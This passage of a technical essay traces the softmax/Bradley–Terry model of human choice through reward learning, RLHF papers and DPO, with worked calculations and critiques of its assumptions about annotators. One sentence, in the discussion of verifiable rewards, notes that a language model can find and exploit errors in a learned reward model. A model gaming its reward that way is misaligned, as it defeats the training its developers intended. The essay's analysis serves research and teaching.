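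Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to a fixed spread before training the agent on them. Under the formula, the scale of the rewards reflects how consistently people answer, but multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best. An error in the assumed noise therefore matters only to the extent that it distorts the relative sizes of the rewards.

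### Ten per cent random answers

In their final method, Christiano and colleagues added to the softmax a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because "human raters have a constant probability of making an error", however large the difference in reward. Under the softmax alone, the chance of an error falls towards zero as the difference grows. The early studies of inverse planning had not tested this kind of fixed error rate.

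Half of the random answers happen to be right, so the probability of preferring option 1 becomes

P(1 over 2) = 0.05 + 0.9/(1 + exp(−Δ))

where Δ is the reward difference in favour of option 1. The next table shows what happens when a person picks the clip that the network considers worse. The push is the size of the loss's slope.

| Reward difference against the chosen clip | Loss, plain softmax | Loss, 10% random answers | Push, plain softmax | Push, 10% random answers |
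|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 1.85 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 5.01 | 2.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 0.0008 |

At a reward difference of 10, the plain softmax gives an answer favoring the lower-reward option a probability of 0.000045, for a loss of 10.0. The revised model gives it 0.05004, for a loss of about 3.0, close to the maximum possible loss of −log 0.05. One careless click on an obvious pair therefore has almost no effect on the fitted rewards under the revised model, whereas under the plain softmax it has as much effect as any single answer can.

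A bounded loss of this kind is not convex. The losses at differences of 0 and 10 average 1.84, but the loss at the midpoint, 5, is 2.88. If an early version of the network is confidently wrong about a pair, a correct answer is treated as a probable human error and barely changes the network, so training can get stuck. Christiano and colleagues gave up convexity in the reward difference to model human error more realistically. This mattered less for them than it would have for McFadden, because the neural network had already made the loss non-convex in its weights.

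The error term can change the inferred rewards considerably. If people prefer one clip to another 94% of the time, the plain softmax implies a reward difference of log(0.94/0.06) = 2.75. The revised model attributes 5 of the 6 percentage points of disagreement to slips, so the difference becomes log(0.89/0.01) = 4.49. No finite difference can produce 97% agreement under the revised model, because it caps agreement at 95%.

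The 10% error rate was an assumption, and Christiano and colleagues did not report measuring how often their contractors made mistakes. They wrote that this and other changes to the basic method had helped in early experiments. They later tested the method with parts removed one at a time, but the error term was not among the parts they listed. Those tests also used answers from the program, which made no errors.

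### Every kind of feedback as a choice

By 2020 researchers were teaching robots through demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections, spoken instructions and several other kinds of feedback. Jeon and colleagues proposed that nearly all of these are Boltzmann-rational choices. To model a kind of feedback this way, a researcher first specifies the choice set, which contains all the options the person had, including those she never mentioned. The researcher then specifies a grounding, which says what robot behaviour each option stands for, because only behaviour has a reward. The probability that the person chooses an option is proportional to exp(β × reward), where the reward is that of the behaviour the option stands for, or the average if it stands for several.

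The off switch example shows why both steps are necessary. A person who switches a robot off doesn't describe a trajectory, but she could have done nothing, so her choice set has two options. Doing nothing stands for the trajectory the robot was about to follow, and pressing the switch stands for the robot's trajectory so far, followed by standing still. The robot can then treat the press as a comparison between two trajectories.

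Suppose the robot is about to cross a rug and assigns a probability of 0.5 to the person minding. Standing still is worth 0. Crossing is worth 1 if she doesn't mind, because it gets the robot to its goal, and −2 if she does. With β = 1, she presses the switch with probability 0.881 if she minds and 0.269 if she doesn't. If she presses it, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.881/(0.881 + 0.269) = 0.77 that she minds. If she watches and doesn't press it, the probability is 0.14.

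The second inference depends entirely on the choice set. If she was in another room, pressing the switch was not an option and her inaction means nothing. Jeon and colleagues acknowledged that unobserved choice sets are risky because the researcher may get them wrong, and that a robot with the wrong model of a person may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand. Their table of feedback types includes these:

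| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of two trajectories | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Any possible trajectory | The trajectory itself |
| Physical correction | Any push on the robot's arm | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Off switch | Pressing it or doing nothing | Standing still from now on, or carrying on |
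| Reward or punishment | Either one | What the robot did, or what the person had expected it to do |
| State of a room | Any state the room could be in | The past human behaviour that would have led to it |

Some earlier methods had to be changed to fit the scheme. One 2019 method learned from the state of a room, for instance inferring from an untrodden carpet that people avoid walking on it. It added up the probabilities of all the past behaviour that could have produced that state. Jeon and colleagues instead averaged the rewards of that behaviour and put the average inside the exponential, which is not equivalent. They could describe a wide range of feedback with one formula partly because they rewrote some of the models to match it.

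With a shared formula, a robot can learn from several kinds of feedback together, such as a demonstration and a press of the off switch. If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, their probabilities multiply, and each kind can have its own β. The robot can also choose which kind of feedback to ask for by computing which is likely to be most informative. In tests on 25-by-25 grids, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were best at first and comparisons became better later, for fine-tuning. But they ran these tests with the perfectly rational version of the model, in which each answer rules out the rewards inconsistent with it. The benefits they found therefore came from specifying the options people chose among and didn't depend on the exponential.

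### A justification after the fact

Ramachandran and Amir chose the exponential because it was easy to reason with. Thirteen years later, Jeon and colleagues noted that Boltzmann-rational policies were already widespread in psychology, economics and AI, and asked, "But why are they a reasonable model?" They answered with a derivation in an appendix.

Jeon and colleagues derived the softmax from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough. They assumed that a person's average reward falls short of the best available by an amount ε. Many choice distributions have the same shortfall, and they selected the one with the highest entropy, which is the softmax. The calculus is the same as for matched feature counts, with reward in place of the features. The value of ε determines β. For options worth 0, 1 and 2, a shortfall of 1 gives β =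 0, a shortfall of 0.42 gives β = 1, and a shortfall of 0.05 gives β = 3.

In this derivation, β measures how much reward a person loses on average through imperfect choices. But like Ziebart and colleagues' argument, the derivation concerns what an observer should assume, not how people choose.

Jeon and colleagues went further and concluded that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality "are in fact equivalent". That is true only of their version of satisficing, in which the person reaches the threshold on average. Simon's satisficer, by their own description, picks an option above the threshold. Suppose three options are worth 0, 1 and 2, and he takes the first one he meets that is worth at least 1. If he is equally likely to meet either acceptable option first, he earns 1.5 on average and never takes the option worth 0. The Boltzmann distribution with the same average has β = 0.83. It gives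 the three options probabilities of 0.12, 0.27 and 0.62, so it predicts that he will take the option worth 0 about one time in eight.

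## Preference training of language models, 2019 to 2026

Researchers at OpenAI began using the softmax to train language models in 2019, a year before Jeon and colleagues derived it from satisficing. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and so to every possible reply to a prompt. Its initial training teaches it to continue text from the internet, not to give people the replies they want. Most people can say which of several summaries is best, though nobody has a formula for a good one.

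### Choosing among four replies

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They wanted it to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Annotators hired through the company Scale AI read a prompt and four replies and picked the best. The reward model was a copy of the language model that produced a single number instead of text. Ziegler and colleagues fitted it by minimising the average of

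−log [exp(r(x, y_b)) / Σᵢ exp(r(x, yᵢ))]

where x is the prompt, the yᵢ are the four replies and y_b is the one the annotator picked. (The paper prints the formula without its minus sign.) This is the softmax rule with a choice set of four and no rationality coefficient, so the network again absorbs β into the size of its rewards. The 10% chance of a random answer, which Christiano and colleagues had included in 2017, is gone, and Ziegler and colleagues gave no reason for dropping it where they introduced the formula.

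"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) explains why annotators were asked to choose the best of four replies. People found it hard to give consistent fine-grained scores, and comparisons had been almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests. Showing four replies also let annotators compare more replies for each prompt they had to read. These are reasons to collect choices, but they don't favour the Boltzmann rule over another choice rule.

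The red bus and blue bus problem can't arise with a single pair, but it returns when annotators choose among four replies. Suppose three replies say much the same thing, the fourth takes a different approach, and annotators like the two approaches equally. Half pick the fourth reply and the rest split evenly among the other three. The softmax then gives the fourth reply a reward log 3 ≈ 1.10 higher than the others, although annotators like it no better. Ziegler and colleagues noted that similar replies played a large role in their training, but mentioned this as a source of disagreement between annotators.

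They then trained the language model by reinforcement learning to earn

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, a copy of π from before this stage. Averaged over π's replies, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has moved from the reference model. The penalty keeps π's replies close to the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable, and it keeps the writing coherent and varied. Most of these papers write the penalty coefficient λ as β, but it is a setting that the researcher chooses, not the rationality coefficient, which describes the annotator.

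After Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model on 5,000 human choices, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. Their summarization models were less successful and, after 60,000 choices, mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Annotators still preferred these summaries to reference summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some annotators looked for copied sentences as a quick check on accuracy. If so, the annotators were consistently applying a rule that the researchers hadn't intended. The softmax allows only for random deviations from reward, so fitting a reward model with it includes such a rule in the estimate of what people want.

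### Pairs and rankings

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, went back to pairs. Their loss for one comparison is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where σ is the logistic function, y_w is the reply the annotator preferred and y_l is the one she rejected. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with β = 1. They read the difference between two rewards as the log odds that their annotators would prefer one summary to the other. There is no random-answer term. They credited the approach to earlier work on learning to rank, the field in which Burges and colleagues had used the same loss for search results in 2005.

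Annotators preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to the human reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Like the results of Christiano and colleagues, this is strong evidence that comparisons are useful for training, but it doesn't test the logistic curve.

In Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the work that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, annotators ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to collect comparisons faster, and a ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs. They used Stiennon and colleagues' loss, averaged over all the pairs in a ranking:

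−(1 / number of pairs) Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022) reports that when the pairs of replies from all prompts were shuffled together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. If a prompt had nine replies, each reply appeared in eight pairs, so the model trained on it eight times in one pass. Processing all the pairs from a prompt at once prevented the overfitting and saved computation.

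The Plackett–Luce model uses Luce's rule to assign a probability directly to a whole ranking. In this model, the annotator picks the best reply from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. For three replies with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the ranking in order of reward has a probability of 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. Each pair within the ranking follows the Bradley–Terry model, so fitting the pairs can recover the same rewards if the Plackett–Luce model is right.

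Splitting a ranking into pairs produces data that are more consistent than the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Suppose replies A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If an annotator judged the three pairs independently, the model predicts that 13% of the time she would contradict herself by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse. A ranking can't contain such a cycle, so splitting it into pairs also removes one kind of evidence against putting all replies on a single scale.

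### A score with "no good reason" to be the reward

At the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers to chat with a language model and choose between two replies at each turn. Their formula is again the logistic:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

It has no rationality coefficient and no random-answer term. The method of fitting the reward model came from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which found that learning from ranked preferences worked much better than imitation. That paper, too, compared kinds of training rather than choice rules.

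Bai and colleagues wrote that there is "no good reason" to use the preference model's score directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, and that they did so for simplicity and because earlier work had. They thought it might be better to penalise bad behaviour more heavily. Raising a reply's chance of beating a rival from 50% to 73% adds 1 to its score, and so does raising it from 95% to 98.1%, but the annotators' choices don't show that these improvements are equally valuable.

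The instructions also determined what a choice meant. Crowdworkers picked the better reply for helpfulness, but for harmlessness they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so the researchers had to reverse those preferences before fitting. Early versions told workers to provoke harm but choose the least harmful reply, which confused them and often led to errors. The random-answer term that Christiano and colleagues used would have modelled such errors better than the plain softmax.

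The interface recorded how strongly a worker preferred a reply, but Bai and colleagues used this information only to discard the weakest preferences, and treated the rest as equal. Suppose that, of 100 judgments comparing replies A and B, 40 clearly favour A, 10 clearly favour B and 50 are close to ties. Discarding the near-ties gives A an 80% win rate and an inferred reward advantage of 1.39. Counting each near-tie as half a win for each side, as Christiano and colleagues did with ties, gives A a 65% win rate and an advantage of 0.62.

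### Disagreement counted as noise

All four projects had many annotators and fitted one reward model to all their choices. Each measured how often people agreed.

| Study | Task | Who | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four, sentiment | Researchers and annotators | 38% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four, Reddit summaries | Researchers and annotators | 46% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four, both tasks | Researchers with each other | About 60% |
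| Stiennon and colleagues | Pairs of summaries | Researchers and annotators | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Pairs of summaries | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Replies to instructions | Annotators with each other | 72.6% |
| Bai and colleagues | Pairs of chat replies | Researchers and crowdworkers | About 63% |

Random guessing would give 25% when annotators choose among four replies and 50% when they choose between two. Stiennon and colleagues got their higher figure by training annotators closely and checking their agreement throughout the project, whereas Bai and colleagues deliberately let crowdworkers use their own idea of helpfulness.

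Thurstone used noise to represent how one observer's reactions vary from day to day. In these projects, the same formula also has to account for disagreement between people who want different things. Agreement rates can't distinguish these two sources of disagreement, as the next table shows for a rate of 73%.

| What the annotators are like | Two people agree | One person, asked twice, agrees |
|---|---|---|
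| All prefer A, but each answer is a slip 16% of the time | 73% | 73% |
| 84% always choose A and 16% always choose B | 73% | 100% |

If reply A wins 84% of its comparisons with reply B, the Bradley–Terry model infers a reward difference of 1.66, whether everyone prefers A and sometimes slips or 84% of annotators always choose A and the rest always choose B. In the first case, the difference measures how reliably a person recognises the better reply. In the second, it measures the size of the majority, and would be the same even if the 84% barely cared and the 16% found A insulting. Asking the same person twice would help to distinguish the two cases, but the loss used to fit the model ignores who made each comparison.

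This interpretation of the noise isn't new, since McFadden had already used the logit for populations with varied tastes. But even if each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, the combined choices of a mixed group usually don't. Suppose half the annotators value A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half choose at random. Overall, 69% prefer A to B and 69% prefer B to C. Multiplying the odds, as the model requires, predicts that 83% will prefer A to C. The actual figure is 74%, because the half who choose at random still split evenly between A and C.

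Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward models carried over to new people. They split their annotators into five groups, trained on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for annotators in the training groups. This suggests that the reward models had learned something the annotators had in common. It doesn't show that individuals had the same tastes, because differences between people largely average out within each group. The annotators had also passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and themselves, rather than to human values in general.

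A reward model that fits annotators' choices well can also be misleading. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies annotators who fall back on habits, such as preferring concise replies or a familiar format, when they don't read closely. If each reply has a fixed habitual appeal, the Bradley–Terry model can represent the resulting choices perfectly, but its reward includes the habit and may rank two replies the opposite way from a careful reader. For example, if the quality that annotators notice favours reply A by 1 and habit favours reply B by 1.5, the log odds favour B by 0.5. The paper shows that, without further restrictions, many combinations of reward, attention and habit produce the same choices.

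### A partial check of the curve

Bai and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with choices they had kept out of training. They grouped pairs of replies by the difference in score and counted how often annotators preferred the higher-scoring reply. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness, the results followed the logistic curve very closely. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident, meaning annotators agreed with it more often than it predicted.

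This is better evidence than a low training loss, but still a lenient test of the choice rule. Training fits the scores so that the logistic probabilities match people's choices, and it can widen or narrow the gaps between scores until the average predicted and observed rates agree. A group of pairs with a predicted rate of 73% would pass even if annotators preferred one reply 96% of the time in half the pairs and 50% of the time in the other half. A network fitted with Thurstone's normal curve might also have passed.

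The predictions became less reliable once reinforcement learning had changed the replies. Crowdworkers preferred the trained models, but not at the rates predicted from their scores. The final reward model also had more trouble telling good replies apart. It predicted 74% of choices between replies from the earliest models, 70% where an earlier reward model had picked the best of several replies, and 67% for models trained by reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues blamed a lack of data at high scores and collected new comparisons roughly every week. The logistic curve may have been adequate throughout, since a reward model can fail on unfamiliar replies whatever curve researchers use to fit it.

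### Direct preference optimization

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning on it takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to fit the language model directly to the comparisons. The method, known as DPO, depends on the partition function cancelling when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's.

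The derivation starts from the same goal as before. For each prompt, choose the probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

To make the probabilities add to one, add a multiplier μ and set the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

r(y) − λ log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] − λ + μ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ) over all possible replies. This is the calculation behind maximum-entropy IRL, with closeness to a reference model in place of entropy. If the reference model gave every reply the same probability, the result would be a softmax with a coefficient of 1/λ. It describes how the trained language model should behave, though, and says nothing about how annotators choose.

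Nobody can compute Z directly. The continuations that Ziegler and colleagues trained on had 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10¹¹³ different replies. Rafailov and colleagues instead took logarithms and solved for the reward:

r(y) = λ log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + λ log Z

Z depends on the prompt but not on the reply, so it cancels when the reward for one reply is subtracted from the reward for another reply to the same prompt. For example, suppose a reference model gives three replies probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and λ = 1. The best policy gives them probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probabilities are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. These are the original rewards minus log Z = 1.027, so each value is still 1 more than the one before.

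Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

−log σ(λ log [π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − λ log [π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)])

Suppose λ = 0.1, and training has so far raised the log probability of the preferred reply by 2 and lowered that of the rejected reply by 1. The preferred reply is now 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected reply is 0.37 times as likely. The implied reward difference is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. The model therefore assigns the annotator's choice a probability of σ(0.3) = 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574 = 0.554. At the start of training, when both log-ratios were zero, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.693.

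In this formula, 0.1 is the value of λ, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The rationality coefficient is implicitly 1, because the Bradley–Terry model that Rafailov and colleagues used does not include one. A rationality coefficient of 0.1 would describe an annotator who chooses almost at random. λ instead determines how far the language model must move from the reference model to match a given choice rate. If annotators prefer one reply 73% of the time, the two log-ratios must differ by 10 when λ is 0.1, but by only 2 when λ is 0.5.

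If annotators choose with a rationality coefficient of β for rewards r measured in a fixed unit, the Bradley–Terry fit recovers βr, and the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient λ is proportional to π_ref exp(βr/λ). Halving β therefore has the same effect on the trained model as doubling λ. If annotators are careless or disagree about a topic, the fitted rewards on that topic are closer together, and the language model changes less. In RLHF with a separate reward model, this depends on how the researcher scales the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to a fixed spread, which removes any information about the overall noise level. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues only shifted theirs by a constant, which keeps that information.

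"Direct Preference Optimization" (Rafailov et al., 2023) called the Bradley–Terry model "a popular choice" and gave no evidence that it describes annotators. The paper's derivation needs the probability of a preference to depend only on the difference between two rewards, and functions other than the logistic also meet that condition. The formula for the optimal policy contains an exponential because of the KL penalty, regardless of how annotators choose.

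The factor of 1 − P (0.426 in the worked example) in the slope of the logistic loss provides a useful weighting. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without it. In their tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF with the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, and it matched or improved on RLHF in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

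### When DPO and RLHF agree

Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the log-ratio form can represent any reward function consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, up to an added constant for each prompt. This constant affects neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. DPO and RLHF therefore arrive at the same model if the comparisons cover all replies, the language model can represent the best policy, and both methods find their exact optimum.

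Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible replies. Suppose there are only three replies, A, B and C, the reference model gives each a probability of 1/3, and annotators have compared only A and B, preferring A 73% of the time. With λ = 1, the DPO loss is lowest whenever A is 2.72 times as likely as B. Probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 satisfy this, but so do 0.073, 0.027 and 0.900, which make C the most likely reply even though nobody judged it. RLHF has no comparisons involving C either, but its reward model scores C by generalising from A and B, and its KL penalty applies to whatever the language model writes, including C. The two methods can therefore produce different language models even if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right about A and B.

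*Mind the Gap* (2026) considers what happens if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. With no limits on the scoring function, the logistic loss is lowest when the difference between two options' scores equals the log odds that the first is preferred to the second. These differences are the true reward differences if the Bradley–Terry model holds, but otherwise there may be no set of scores that matches all the log odds. The paper still proves guarantees that connect a low training loss to good rankings, with extra terms for the error that remains even with the best available scores. It covers only scoring methods because they dominate current practice, and it notes that no single score can represent cyclic preferences.

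### The loss in 2026

The Bradley–Terry loss remains the usual way to fit a reward model to comparisons. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the most common objective, and says pairwise comparisons are popular because they are simple and suit probabilistic models of choice. It also warns that reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident.

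Recent authors who teach the loss tend to defend it as a convenience. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes that the model is "useful because it gives a simple loss", not because it captures everything that makes preferences vary. He lists ambiguity, fatigue, instructions, expertise and disagreement about values among the things that affect the labels, and says the model doesn't imply that human values are literally scalar or logistic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the loss in two lines and then lists its limitations. For example, the model doesn't allow for ties, and it gives a reply the same reward whatever the alternatives were. The suggested remedies include requiring a minimum gap between the two scores and using separate scores for helpfulness, safety and accuracy.

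Other papers keep the Bradley–Terry loss and address reward models' flaws in other ways. Reward models are often biased towards surface features that happen to go with good replies in their training data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trains a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss on a public set of comparisons, estimates how each training pair affects such biases, and retrains with a different weight on each pair. This changes how much each choice counts but not the assumed rule by which people choose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single score is not a probability that a reply is correct, and recommends a separate calibration step for anyone who needs that probability. Bai and colleagues' calibration result doesn't contradict this, since it concerned differences between scores.

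Developers don't need a model of human choice when a computer can check the answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code passes its tests. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) contrasts this reward, which is 1 if the reply passes and 0 if it fails, with the real-valued scores of RLHF. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this stage of training, relies almost entirely on such rewards. It gives two reasons: a program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, and a language model can more easily find and exploit the errors of a learned reward model. The book keeps learned reward models for tasks such as open-ended helpfulness, which a program mostly can't check.

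The exponential can remain even when no annotator chooses anything. If the developer keeps the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct reply by exp(1/λ). At λ = 0.5, a model that is right 20% of the time would be right 65% of the time. This exponential follows from the training objective and is not an assumption about how people choose.

Language models can also replace the annotators. Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work in which a language model judges replies for qualities such as harmlessness, using a human-written rubric. If the judge picks the better of two replies, developers can use its choices in the same Bradley–Terry loss, which then models a machine's choices. If the judge grades each reply and the developer uses the grade as the reward, the training needs no choice model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists ratings, rule-by-rule annotations and written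 critiques as alternatives to pairs, but describes pairs as still common. Textbooks and research papers are better evidence of what researchers regard as standard than of what any one company uses in its latest model.

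## Tests against human choices, 2016 to 2026

Researchers in 2026 still call Boltzmann rationality the standard model of human choice, sometimes in papers that also criticise it. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) call it standard in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, which is about correcting for the biases the model leaves out. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) call the Bradley–Terry model foundational for RLHF and add that people violate its assumptions in practice.

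Other researchers keep the model because they can prove things with it. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, studied an observer who watches someone still discovering what she likes, such as a new user of a film service. If the observer knows only that the user's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, he can learn which option she likes best. He can't in general learn how much she likes the others, because she may never choose them. If her choices approach the softmax, he can work out every reward difference from how often she chooses each option:

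R(a) = (1/β) log(share of choices that went to a) + constant

Replacing the exponential with another choice rule would yield different rewards from the same choice shares. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that the Boltzmann model doesn't capture bounded rationality, because a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know the exact value of every option.

### Three assumptions in one formula

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that the chance of a mistake follows the logistic curve, and that making a mistake once doesn't make the same mistake more likely next time. Reward-learning researchers usually also assume that people compare the sum of the rewards in each clip or trajectory. The formula further assumes that each option has a single value, which is the same for everyone whose choices the researcher pools.

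Each of these assumptions can be false while the others are true. Someone's mistakes may follow the logistic curve exactly even though she is judging effort rather than results. A group of people may never make a mistake and still disagree about what is good. To find out which assumption has failed, a researcher has to hold the other two fixed. The maze experiments couldn't do this because they measured what observers expected. The taxi study couldn't either, because it compared softmax models only with each other and with methods that gave no probabilities.

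### Mistakes that repeat

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) tested the assumption that a person's mistakes are independent. Laidlaw and Dragan pointed out that under the Boltzmann model of trajectories, the probability of the next action depends only on the current state. An observer who already knows a person's reward therefore can't use her past mistakes to predict her next one. In their example, a person can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. The model still predicts route B for the fifth day.

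People have habits, so Laidlaw and Dragan applied the exponential to whole policies instead of trajectories:

p(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

where J(π) is the total reward that a person following policy π can expect. They called this the Boltzmann policy distribution. The observer starts with this distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule as he watches the person act.

Suppose a commuter has only two routes and takes the slower one with probability q, which gives a βJ of −2q. Laidlaw and Dragan's model also requires a starting distribution over policies, and the one they use gives more weight to policies that nearly always choose the same action in the same situation. The model then predicts a 20% chance of the slower route before any observation, 71% after one trip by that route and 93% after four. The ordinary Boltzmann model makes the same prediction on the fifth day as on the first.

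The test used recordings, collected by other researchers, of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soup. Laidlaw and Dragan chose three kitchen layouts and used each model to predict a player's next action from everything the player had done so far. They scored the models by cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability given to the action the player took. Lower is better, and a uniform guess among the game's six actions scores log 6 ≈ 1.79.

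| Model | Human data it used | Prediction of the next action |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal play, learned by playing against itself | None | No better than random |
| Boltzmann rationality | None | No better than random |
| Boltzmann policy distribution | The current game so far, under three minutes | Nearly as good as imitation |
| Imitation | A separate set of human games | Best or close to it |

This is a much more direct test than the earlier ones, because real people made the choices and the game supplied the reward. But the result for Boltzmann rationality partly reflects how Laidlaw and Dragan set β. They did not fit it to the human players. Instead, they used β = 10 for both Boltzmann models, the lowest value at which simulated players earned more than almost nothing. With β = 0 the ordinary model guesses at random, so a fitted β could not have done worse than random and might have done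 better. But no value of β would have let the model learn from a player's repeated mistakes.

The pace of the game also affected the results. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing. A three-minute game has about 1,200 time steps, so a player who pauses for half a second to think records about three "stay" actions. Laidlaw and Dragan tried a model with no information about reward, which learned from each player's actions alone. It did well on the full data, largely by predicting "stay". When they left those actions out, it did badly, and Boltzmann rationality became a better predictor, although it still did worse than the policy distribution and imitation. Some of Boltzmann rationality's poor score on the full data therefore came from players hesitating rather than choosing the wrong action.

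The policy distribution keeps the exponential but applies it to whole policies. Its success is evidence that people repeat their mistakes, but the test didn't compare the exponential with another curve. Laidlaw and Dragan also trained computer partners for human players. Partners trained with the policy distribution did consistently better across the layouts than those trained with Boltzmann rationality, but the "human" in that test was a program that imitated recorded play. Laidlaw and Dragan did not try to infer a reward from the recordings. They argued that if the Boltzmann model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the right reward from behaviour alone.

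### Biases that look like preferences

Habits can make mistakes systematic, and so can false beliefs and inconsistent discounting of the future. In 2016 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman modeled people with these last two problems in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. In hyperbolic discounting, a common model of inconsistent discounting, a reward t hours away is worth only 1/(1 + kt) of its full value. Suppose k = 1, and someone can either have a snack worth 6 or wait an hour longer for a meal worth 10. Five hours before the snack, it is worth 6/6 = 1 to her and the meal is worth 10/7 = 1.43, so she plans to wait. When the snack is in front of her, it is worth 6 and the meal is worth 5, so she eats the snack.

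She would do the same every day. An observer who fits a softmax with fixed values to what she eats will conclude that she prefers the snack, and more days of data will make him more certain. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list the 2016 paper among those showing that explicitly modelling a person's suboptimality can improve reward inference. But its human participants, like those in the maze experiments, were observers who inferred preferences from other agents' choices.

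Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much harm it does to assume the wrong model of human choice. They simulated people because an experimenter can't choose which bias a real participant has or check an inferred reward against the true one. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the best available total of immediate reward and discounted future value, and changed one part of it for each bias. A myopic person discounts too heavily or plans only a few steps ahead. An optimist exaggerates the probability of good outcomes. Someone with what they called an extremal bias cares about the best moment of an experience instead of its total.

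They tested inference on 20 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states and 64 possible reward functions. The score was again −log of a probability, this time the probability the observer gave to the true reward. An observer who ignored the behaviour and treated all 64 as equally likely would score log 64 = 4.16. Observers who knew the person's bias often did well. Those who assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10 did far worse, in some cases worse than if they had ignored the behaviour.

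Evidence can mislead an observer, as a small example shows. A myopic person always takes a nearby prize, although she values a distant one 3 units more. The observer initially thinks the distant prize is equally likely to be worth 3 units more or 3 units less to her than the nearby one. He then watches her take the nearby prize three times.

| β the observer assumes | Probability he gives to the truth | Log loss |
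|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores her choices) | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 9.0 |
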